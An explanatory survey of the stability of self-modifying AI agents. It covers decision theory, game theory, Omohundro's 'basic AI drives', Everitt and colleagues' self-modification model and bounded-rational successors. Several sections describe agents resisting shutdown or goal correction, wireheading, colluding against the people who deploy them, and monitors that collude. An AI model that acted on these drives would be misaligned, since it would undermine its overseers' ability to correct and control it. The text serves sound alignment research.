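# The stability of self-modifying AI agents under cooperation and corruption

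## Preferences, games and self-modification: the concepts needed

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that pursues a goal and can change its own code, its way of choosing actions (its policy) or the goal itself. Building a better program and handing the work over to it also counts as self-modification, because the effect is the same for the people who rely on the work. The modified version or replacement is called the successor. Researchers study whether the goals that designers give such agents survive many successive changes, and whether several of these agents behave in a way that anybody wanted when they interact. Most of the tools come from decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose, and game theory, the study of agents whose choices affect one another. Microeconomics applies both to trade, contracts and markets.

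Textbook models of choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare that agent to someone playing a video game, who never has to think about his own brain. An agent that is part of its environment can improve itself, so it has to consider whether an improvement will alter its original goals. Building a successor raises a related problem. The first agent holds all the power because it chooses which successor to build, but the successor may be far more intelligent.

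Companies already use AI systems to build AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). METR, an independent research organisation, reached its findings in November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, mostly because of AI, and that human researchers were still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had redacted much of the evidence, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that, in METR's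 view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theory starts from a preference ordering, which ranks options from worst to best and allows ties. Saying that a machine "prefers" an option need not imply that it feels anything. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, and that definition is enough here. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead treat preferences as judgments that explain choices.

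A ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, of any two options, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. Whether rationality requires completeness is an open dispute, and it matters for agents designed to accept shutdown. A ranking is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. If a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, the options can be numbered so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. For example, an even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 preserves the order of the options but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the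 higher average.

Lotteries supply the missing information. Suppose an agent ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. Offer it a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and raise p until the agent is indifferent. Say that happens at p = 3/4. Put the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the utility of each prize times its probability, added up:

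1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 as well. We can now use these utilities to predict choices the agent has not yet been offered. It will give up Bangkok for a 90% chance of Cardiff (expected utility 0.9) but keep it when the chance is only 60% (0.6). The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and every choice stays the same. Comparing one agent's 3/4 with another's, or adding up several agents' utilities, therefore requires a further assumption.

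Everything so far assumes that the agent judges lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern lotteries. Under Continuity, if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under Independence, if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B inside a lottery and leaving the rest unchanged never makes the lottery worse.

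People doubt each condition. Many would refuse any gamble between death and ten dollars, which violates Continuity, though the same people would risk death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The objection to Independence is more serious. The economist Maurice Allais posed two choices about a draw from 100 tickets. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both.

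People who choose this way do not seem confused, so it seems safer to treat the four conditions as a design choice than as a requirement of rationality. A single numerical scale can be used to reason about an agent built to meet them, but an agent that doesn't meet them may have no utility function. The conditions also don't restrict what an agent's goals are, so it can meet them whether it ranks Amsterdam above Cardiff or Cardiff above Amsterdam.

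### A cycle that loses money

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose preferences violate it will pay money and get nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can then offer the same swaps again.

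A candidate who knows the dean's plan in advance can escape the simple version of this. Suppose only the last swap carries a fee. He foresees that once he holds B he will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave him with A minus the fee. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson replies by moving the fee to the first offer. The dean makes up to three offers, and the offers end as soon as the candidate accepts one. The first is to pay a small fee and keep A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a small fee, and he pays the fee because he prefers the latter. He could keep A for free by refusing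 all three offers, but he foresees that he would accept the second.

The claim is only that in some possible situation an agent with cyclic preferences pays for something it could have kept, because of the structure of its preferences and not because of ignorance. The agent won't necessarily go broke, since someone, or some run of circumstances, has to make the offers. Some philosophers reply that an agent could adopt a plan and stick to it, but Gustafsson rejects this. He also grants that his case for Continuity is only almost a money pump. The argument for transitivity is strong, and an agent that often trades with clever strangers has more reason than most to care about it.

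### The Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent with faultless preferences can still do badly when the result depends on someone else. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation that could arise in a game. In a game with one simultaneous move, it is just the move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The numbers are utilities, with Row's before Column's.

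| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out.

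Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone goes from 3 to 5. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more, so it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Identifying a Pareto improvement doesn't require comparing one player's utility with the other's.

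Players can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them even if none is selfish, because the payoffs already include everything they care about, including other people. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each also values street cleaning in its own town at 3 units per dollar, and in the other's town at nothing. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning streets, whatever the other does, so both clean streets. Each has satisfied its preferences as far as its own choice allows, but gets 10,000 units less than if both had given to the climate.

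Real people often cooperate anyway. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and they did not settle into constant defection. John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that repetition changes the game. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. With the payoffs above, continued cooperation has an expected value of 3/(1 − p), while defecting now is worth 5 for this round plus an expected p/(1 − p) for later rounds. Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever p is 1/2 or more. Taking turns at defecting would earn each player an average of only 2.5 a round. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Programs that can read each other's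 code can cooperate in another way, described in a later section.

### Two kinds of stability

An agent has goal stability if it can change its utility function but chooses not to, and passes that function on to its successors. A system of agents has collective stability if no agent or group of agents gains by leaving the pattern of behaviour that the designers wanted. Goal stability, even when strong, does not necessarily produce collective stability.

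A game from Conitzer and Oesterheld makes the assumption hard to keep. Two agents each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. People care about that overall quality, q. Each agent's utility is q plus a small bonus, which is 4 if its own part is the worse one, 2 if the parts are equal and 0 otherwise. The agents thus want nearly what people want. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, the other then does better at 5, and the undercutting continues down to 0. The only equilibrium is quality 0 from both, which gives each agent 2 and people nothing. With finer quality steps, even a tiny bonus is enough to cause this, because if neighbouring levels are s apart, undercutting an equal rival raises an agent's utility whenever the bonus for being lower is more than 2s. Locking both utility functions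 permanently, in every successor, would not prevent this outcome.

Conversely, a pattern of behavior can persist without goal stability. Suppose two delivery robots share a road and both keep left, as their designers intended. If one of them rewrites its goal and takes up litter collection, it has no more reason than before to drive on the right, where it would hit the other robot. The traffic pattern holds because it suits a wide range of goals, and it would fail only if a robot came to want a collision.

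Collective stability is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it also requires that no group of players can gain by changing their actions together. Suppose the two players in the table are pricing programs for rival shops, "cooperate" means setting a high price, and the designers of the market want competition, which here is mutual defection. Neither program gains by switching to a high price on its own, but both gain by switching together, at the buyers' expense. This is collusion, meaning cooperation that benefits the agents but defeats the purpose of the people who deployed them. If the designers want mutual cooperation instead, each program gains by defecting on its own. No cell of the table is collectively stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Designers who want a collectively stable outcome have to change the game through repetition, penalties, different preferences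 or greater transparency (how much one agent can learn about another's code or preferences before acting).

### Two kinds of disturbance

Either kind of stability can break down because of something inside an agent or somebody outside it. Internal corruption is damage to an agent's goals, reward signal or reasoning that arises within the agent or from its own changes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. Even with no enemy involved, the sub-agent may then propose plans that look purely profitable but would wreck the world. The same can happen by accident, when an agent searches a very large space of possible programs for one that works and finds one with aims of its own.

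External interference is an attempt by another party to change, stop or exploit the agent. The dean with the three contracts is an example, but he could exploit the candidate only because the candidate's preferences were cyclic, and the cycle did no harm until he came along. A defence against one sort of trouble may therefore prevent the other. It may also block help, since some interference is friendly. Engineers who try to correct a mistake in an agent's utility function are interfering with it, and goal stability alone gives the agent no reason to let them.

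## Omohundro's self-improving economic agent

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, argued that almost any sufficiently capable agent would resist people who tried to change its goals. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) applied John von Neumann's microeconomics to programs that rewrite themselves. Omohundro (2008) gave a shorter and more intuitive version in *The Basic AI Drives*. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Its designers give it no instinct for self-preservation, but it can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in systems with almost any goal, unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

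### From editing code to having a utility function

Omohundro assumes little about how the system works. It may be a neural network or a theorem prover, as long as it has goals, predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action it expects to serve those goals best. One such action is rewriting its own code. If a chess robot gives itself a faster algorithm, the change helps in every later game, so even a small improvement can add up to a large benefit. Mistakes can have equally lasting effects. If the robot garbled the description of its own goal, it might work against that goal from then on, so Omohundro expects it to study itself carefully before changing anything.

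Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification for long. A capable system would treat a lock on its code as another obstacle to its goal. If designers instead gave it an aversion to editing its code, better code would still be useful to it. It could put the better algorithm into an outside assistant, hire someone to run it, or add a layer of software that it could reprogram without triggering the aversion.

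Omohundro next considers the changes that later versions of the system will make to themselves. The present version best achieves its goals if those changes serve the same goals. Goals that are only implicit in the code could easily be lost in a rewrite, so the system has a reason to work out what its goals are and write them down. This is plausible for an agent with good foresight, but Omohundro only sketches the argument. He assumes that the system can identify its goals from its own code and that it has definite goals to identify.

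Writing the goals as a utility function lets a robot that values both chess and checkers use numerical weights to decide how much time to give each. The robot also has to act without knowing how much an hour spent on a new opening will improve its play, so it needs expected values. Omohundro supports this formally with a reworked version of the expected utility theorem. In a 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he explained that an AI with a complicated history may not obey anyone's list of axioms, so it is better to show what a system loses by violating them. These losses come from "vulnerabilities", his term for anything that uses up a system's space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work) with no benefit by the system's own standards.

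Cyclic preferences are one vulnerability, even without a dean to exploit them. A traveller with cyclic preferences about three cities around San Francisco Bay will burn fuel driving in circles. Other vulnerabilities concern uncertainty. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 60% to rain and 60% to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and collects one dollar whether or not it rains. Omohundro calls these Dutch bets. According to the theorem, a system with neither sort of vulnerability acts as if it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates on evidence by Bayes' rule.

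This step has a proof, but the proof establishes less than the argument requires. It shows that some utility function fits the system's choices, but not that the system stores one. It leaves open what counts as a loss, since a traveller who enjoys the drive around the bay loses nothing. It also assumes that the system's preferences are complete, an assumption that some designs for agents that accept shutdown drop.

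### Does self-improvement lead to one place?

The theorem describes a system without vulnerabilities, but doesn't show that self-improving systems will become like that. Omohundro argues that they will by comparing self-improvement with evolution. A bird once mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only if such bumpers were common enough for the birds that ignored them to leave more offspring. Natural selection fixes weaknesses that something is already exploiting, while a system that can inspect its own design can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and has an incentive to repair them if the repair takes few enough resources.

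Omohundro expects real systems to only approximate perfect rationality, because finding the best action usually takes far too much computation. They will use their computing power where it matters most. But he thinks systems will mostly move toward rationality rather than away from it, because one that already maximises expected utility will judge almost any departure from doing so as a loss. He allows that a system with a mistaken model of the world might benefit from such a departure by accident, and that a system that cares about others might become less rational by giving them some of its computing resources.

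Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI control, accepts that there is pressure towards expected utility but disputes how much follows from it. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, he describes an "unlosing" agent that keeps its odd preferences and a record of its past decisions. It departs from those preferences only when following them would make it lose something for no gain. This removes the vulnerability without the agent first having to write down a utility function. The pressure also depends on the agent's situation, ranging from none for an agent that makes one decision to a lot for an agent that makes trillions of related ones.

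Armstrong also reports that satisficers, agents that accept any option above some threshold, could turn into almost anything. A chess robot content with any plan that wins at least ten games a month would accept a successor that wins exactly ten, or one that takes over every computer it can reach to win ten million. Armstrong adds that an agent that only roughly maximises one utility function might end up maximising a different one. The process that is supposed to make a system's goals clear could therefore change them. This seems to me a more serious gap than the doubts about rationality, because the protective drives only start once the system has definite goals to protect.

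### Protecting the utility function

Suppose the system does end up with an explicit utility function U, and someone proposes replacing it with V. The agent will later choose the plan with the highest expected U if it keeps U, or the highest expected V if it adopts V. It decides whether to switch while it still has U, so it compares the two plans by expected U. By that measure, the plan chosen under V can tie with the plan chosen under U but never beat it. For example, a robot that has time for 100 games a day and spends them all on chess would play only 50 games of chess if a new utility function made it split the day evenly with checkers, which is a loss of 50 games by its current utility function.

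The reasoning is sound if the same plans are available under either function and the function affects the world only through the plan the agent picks. Omohundro states the argument in words, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues later tested it in a formal model of a learning agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist rewrites its utility function so that it loves burning them. Its future self would then destroy the books its present self collects. He expects systems to guard against this by storing copies of the utility function in several places, using error-correcting codes against accidents, and using encryption or hashing to detect tampering. They would need to be particularly careful while modifying themselves, because an attacker can disguise a harmful change as an upgrade.

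An agent can keep its utility function intact and still go wrong if it measures utility badly. Eurisko, a learning program from 1976, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule soon gained a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. The chess robot could similarly increase the counter in its memory that records wins. People call this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food.

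Omohundro thinks a well-designed robot would refuse. If its utility function refers to games won in the world, it can predict that it would win fewer games if it changed itself to spend its time increasing the counter, so it rates that change as bad. If its utility function refers to the counter, it will correctly conclude that increasing the counter is the best thing it can do. The defence therefore depends on the designers having specified the real goal rather than a signal that usually accompanies it. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concludes that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving systems remains unsolved. Omohundro expects such systems to need something like an internal police force or immune system, which would also have to avoid becoming corrupt, but he leaves the mechanism open.

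### When an agent gains by changing its goals

Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. One is a utility function that refers to itself, such as "the total time during which my utility function is zero". The agent can gain utility only by rewriting the function, after which it has no reason to do anything. He considers this unlikely, since designers want to influence the world and not just the contents of a memory. Another arises when storing the function takes up a large share of the agent's resources. The agent may then delete parts it never expects to use, at the risk of needing them if circumstances change.

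The last exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, matters most when agents interact. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 by raiding an agent, and the agent would lose 6. If the agent retaliated, the attacker would lose 10 and the agent would lose another 2. After a raid, the agent does better by not retaliating. The attacker knows this, so it raids. Now suppose the agent adds a term to its utility function that makes retaliation worth 3, and proves to the attacker that it has done so. The attacker can now expect to lose 5 overall, so it stays away. The agent has avoided a loss of 6, as measured by its original utility function, by changing its goals.

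The change is also risky, because if the attacker misjudges and raids anyway, the agent will retaliate and lose 8 instead of 6 by its original standard. The change is useless unless the agent can prove that it made it. Other researchers have since studied how to choose an agent's preferences for their effect on rivals, which a later section covers.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds less dramatic cases. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might agree to keep only some of its goals if the alternative is destruction, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to avoid prison. Omohundro still calls these situations "rare and artificial". That may be true for a chess robot acting alone, but threats, payments and surrenders are common among competing agents.

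A system may also build helpers with different goals from its own. A chess robot that needs a lot of sorting done could build an assistant that cares only about sorting algorithms. Omohundro warns that designers can overlook this possibility. For example, a rule that each robot may want only one offspring fails if the robot can build one offspring that wants many.

### Cooperation and conflict between self-improving systems

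Omohundro turned to groups of such systems in two talks in early 2009, which are much less well known than the papers. He starts from the observation that the same parties often cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. Omohundro distinguishes three sources of cooperation:

- **Synergy**, where both sides gain by acting together. In lichen, the fungus supplies water and support, and the algae supply food.
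- **Avoided mutual loss**, which he calls avoiding "dysergy". A predator and a gazelle compete over the gazelle's meat, but both benefit from skipping a chase that the predator would lose.
- **Compassion**, where at least one side cares about how the other fares.

Each source explains why cooperation would be worthwhile, but not why it would last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could avoid a mutual loss by cooperating, but they defect anyway. Compassion can remove the temptation to defect by changing the payoffs, but only if the players have enough of it and direct it at each other, which the two charitable funds did not.

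Omohundro (2009) argues in *Creating a Cooperative Future* that a superintelligence with a rival would try to make its structure and behaviour so complex that the rival wastes resources on sensing, storing and predicting them. Without rivals, it would tend towards a compact, energy-efficient structure. The ideal pattern for use against a rival takes few resources to produce and many to work out. He argues that this would let some weaker systems survive alongside stronger ones, because posing hard problems is easier than solving them. That assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

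The conjecture may not be enough, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while the weaker system needs puzzles that it can produce quickly and that are nearly always hard. Cryptographers rely on a stronger assumption for the same reason. A puzzle also doesn't protect the weaker system from an attacker who doesn't need to solve it, such as one who can destroy the system outright. Omohundro's "energy encryption" is meant to deter an attacker who wants resources. The weaker system scrambles its free energy so that no one else can use it, and throws away the key if anyone takes over. The attacker would then do better to trade, but only if the weaker system can make its threat to throw away the key credible too.

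Omohundro calls the resulting stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction". He links it to a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Players who can count the rounds will defect in the last one, since nothing follows it, and then by the same reasoning in the one before, and so on back to the first. But players with limited memory can sustain cooperation if following a complicated pattern of moves uses up that memory, because they then can't track when the end is coming. The theorem applies to machines of fixed size, whereas a self-improving system could add memory and start counting again.

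### A "rational peace" and how to enforce it

Distraction uses up resources on all sides, and Omohundro thinks this would motivate a "rational peace". Suppose two equally strong systems have 10 units of resources each and spend 4 on distraction, leaving each with 6. Under a treaty, each spends 1 unit on monitoring and keeps 9, so both prefer the treaty. But if one drops its defences while the other secretly keeps them, the first may lose everything, leaving the second with 16 units (both stocks minus the 4 it spent on defences). The payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so wanting peace is not enough to get it. A system strong enough to win outright may not want peace, and Omohundro's 2008 paper notes that such a system could be under pressure to strike first.

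Omohundro therefore sets requirements for a social contract among humans, AIs and hybrids. The participants must enforce it themselves. It must be stable against malicious entities, accidental runaway, collusion and deception, and it must preserve cooperative human values such as human rights and property rights. His example of a contract that largely enforces itself is driving on the right, which holds for the same reason as the delivery robots' habit of keeping left. Changing sides takes coordinated action, as when Sweden switched on 3 September 1967. Driving is an easy case, though, because hardly anyone wants to drive on the wrong side, whereas violators profit in two other cases he lists, overfishing and pollution.

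For those harder cases he proposes that systems reveal their source code and utility functions, so that others can check what they will do. Mathematical proofs would show that a system stays within agreed limits, and "provably limited escrow agents" would act as trusted go-betweens. Participants would monitor one another, but only for what the contract specifies. Groups would punish violators, and no individual could become powerful enough to ignore the group. Because punishing uses resources and everyone would rather leave it to others, the contract would also punish those who fail to punish.

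The slides list these tools without explaining how they fit together. Revealing code helps against deception only if others can confirm that it is the code being run. Mutual monitoring helps against a lone cheat, but the monitors could collude with those they watch, and "watching the watchers" adds another group that could collude. Peace also requires systems to make their code readable after conflict has rewarded them for hiding it, and the first to do so is exposed until the others follow. Omohundro acknowledges that people would need AIs to design these arrangements and would have to trust those AIs. He suggests starting with software and manufacturing hardware whose limits engineers can prove. Later work on programs that read each other's code supplies some of the missing game theory.

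### Armstrong's caveats

Armstrong calls it "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification. His conditions exclude most of Omohundro's exceptions. Other agents must care only about the agent's decisions, not its internal structure, which rules out the threat that depends on a rival being able to inspect the agent's utility function. The agent must be under no social pressure to become something different, which rules out surrender and rehabilitation. Its limited memory and computing power must not affect its motivations, which rules out deleting goals to save space.

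Omohundro's peace plan deliberately violates the first two conditions. Systems that publish their utility functions invite others to care about their internals, and a treaty is a form of social pressure. His list of what a rational peace might contain includes "changes to utility function". An agent that would always protect its goals if it were alone may therefore have good reason to trade some of them away when it negotiates with others. This could help people who want to influence such agents, but a hostile party could also demand changes to their goals.

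Armstrong also requires that problems of "self-trust" and acausal trade make no difference. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Self-trust is the more immediate problem, since an agent may have no safe way to build a successor if it can't rely on the successor's reasoning.

A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that an agent may not know whether a modification will preserve its preferences, and may go ahead anyway because the expected gain is high. Suppose an upgrade has a 95% chance of doubling the utility the agent can produce and a 5% chance of destroying its goals and producing nothing. The expected result is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 times the present level, so the agent accepts. After 14 such upgrades, expected utility is about 8,000 times higher, but the probability that the original goals have survived is only 0.95¹⁴, or about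 49%. The agent has probably lost its goals, even though it valued them correctly at every step. Omohundro expects agents to study themselves carefully, which would reduce the 5% risk, but how much depends on what an agent can prove about a successor before building it.

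## A learning agent that can rewrite its own goals

Omohundro argued that an agent will protect its goals because it judges every proposed change by the goals it has now. But designers may build an agent that judges changes differently, either on purpose or by accident. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues analyzed other ways of judging a change and found that one of them gives a learning agent good reason to abandon its goals.

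### Actions that choose the successor

In the standard model of a learning agent, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent's policy picks an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The agent also has beliefs, which give the probability of each percept after each action, and a utility function, which scores every step between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the next step's utility by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the following step's by γ², and so on, so later steps count for less. The maximum total is 1/(1 − γ), which an agent gets if its utility is 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10.

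Everitt and colleagues change this model by giving each action two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy that will pick the next action. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy again. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its successor then does whatever scores best on that function. The agent can still select any policy this way, because every policy is the best one for some utility function. For example, a function could give 1 for doing what the policy would do and 0 for anything else.

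Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A program that improves at chess by playing follows a single policy throughout, since that policy already specifies how it responds to experience. But a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has modified itself, because the damage changes the policy it follows.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues' example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether somebody has just won, and its utility function is that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the agent's utility function with "return 1", which assigns the maximum utility to everything.

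The original example has no numbers, so suppose good play earns 0.6 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Continuing to play well is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that the agent can send the command and make an ordinary move in the same step. Its successor will value every move equally, so it will play more or less at random and earn almost nothing by the old standard. Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it values the future.

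| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to choose later moves | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its successor's | 6 | About 0.6 |

For the hedonistic agent, always choosing "return 1" is an optimal policy, whatever it does on the board. No step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the rewrite achieves that value. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts that its successor will play terrible chess, because terrible chess also scores 1 on the new function. Everitt and colleagues associate this way of valuing the future with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. After the rewrite, the agent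 may not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that it can keep scoring 1.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. If two plans contain the same chess moves and differ only in the successor they choose, the agent forecasts both as if its present policy will remain in place, so the forecasts and their values are identical. Whether it sends the command depends on how it breaks ties. The danger is therefore that it will modify itself by accident, as a robot might damage its own circuits because it doesn't foresee any harm in doing so.

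The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the good move it makes while sending the command and close to 0 for everything after that, so it keeps its utility function. More generally, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the first policy considered a successor that would respond suboptimally to even one percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so choosing this successor would be worth strictly less than keeping the present policy, and an optimal policy wouldn't choose it. The successor it does choose must therefore respond optimally to every percept, and the same argument then applies to each later successor.

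In earlier work on the same question, Bill Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of the ignorant agent, so it offers little protection. Everitt and colleagues' result covers all optimal policies. It still allows harmless changes, such as switching to a faster algorithm that picks the same moves, so designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function and then work out the exceptions.

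The theorem protects the agent's behaviour, but not necessarily its goals. If a successor with the "return 1" function broke its ties in favour of good chess, the realistic agent would lose nothing by choosing it. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor could behave badly after a move that the agent would never choose, which matters if a fault makes the agent play that move anyway.

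A realistic agent also protects things designers might want to change. If its original utility function contains a mistake, the agent will resist correction (discussed in a later section). If designers want the agent to learn its goals gradually by updating its utility function, it has a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning. And if a rule makes it occasionally try unfamiliar actions, it may delete the rule, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

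### What the theorem assumes

The theorem lets the agent make any modification at any time. This overstates what real agents can do, but it makes the result stronger, since an agent that refuses harmful changes when all of them are available will also refuse when only a few are. Other assumptions are harder to meet:

- The agent's first policy is exactly optimal.
- Modifications affect neither its beliefs nor its utility function. What it observes depends on its moves in the world and never on the code it is running.
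- It knows which actions modify it and what each modification will do.
- Nobody else modifies it.
- The original utility function captures what the designers want.

An agent that negotiates with others can easily violate the assumption about beliefs. Carl Shulman's retaliating agent from the previous section violates it because the attacker responds to the agent's code.

No real system satisfies the assumption of exact optimality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) allows the agent's choice to fall short of the best one by up to ε in expected discounted utility. This does limited harm if the agent can't modify itself, because it uses the same procedure at every step and each choice falls short by at most ε. A self-modifying agent, however, may have replaced itself with a successor whose choices have no such limit.

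Discounting determines how bad that successor can be. At step 1, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t − 1), so if it tolerates a loss of ε now, it will tolerate an expected loss of up to ε/γ^(t − 1) at step t. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss.

Suppose the chess agent tolerates a loss of 0.1. It could choose a chain of successors that play well for 39 steps and then play at random forever. At the switch, the agent loses everything it could still have earned, which is worth 6. Discounted to the first step, that loss is 6 × 0.9³⁹, or just under 0.1, so the agent may accept the plan. With γ = 0.5, it could switch to random play after four steps. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain to prove that agents can come close to their bound.

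Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care that little about step 40, they have lost almost nothing. But if they chose the discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the agent can fail badly at something they care about. Tětek and colleagues look only at the worst case, so a typical agent with small errors may do much better. They also doubt that an agent could protect itself just by knowing that it makes errors, since its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors. An outside check on each successor, which the next section covers, has less of this weakness.

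### Wrong beliefs do less damage over time

Limited knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. By the 2016 theorem, such an agent won't choose a successor that is worse by its own standards, so its original error persists but doesn't grow.

If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65 with the same numbers. Mistaken beliefs can do more harm because small errors about each step add up to large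 errors about the distant future.

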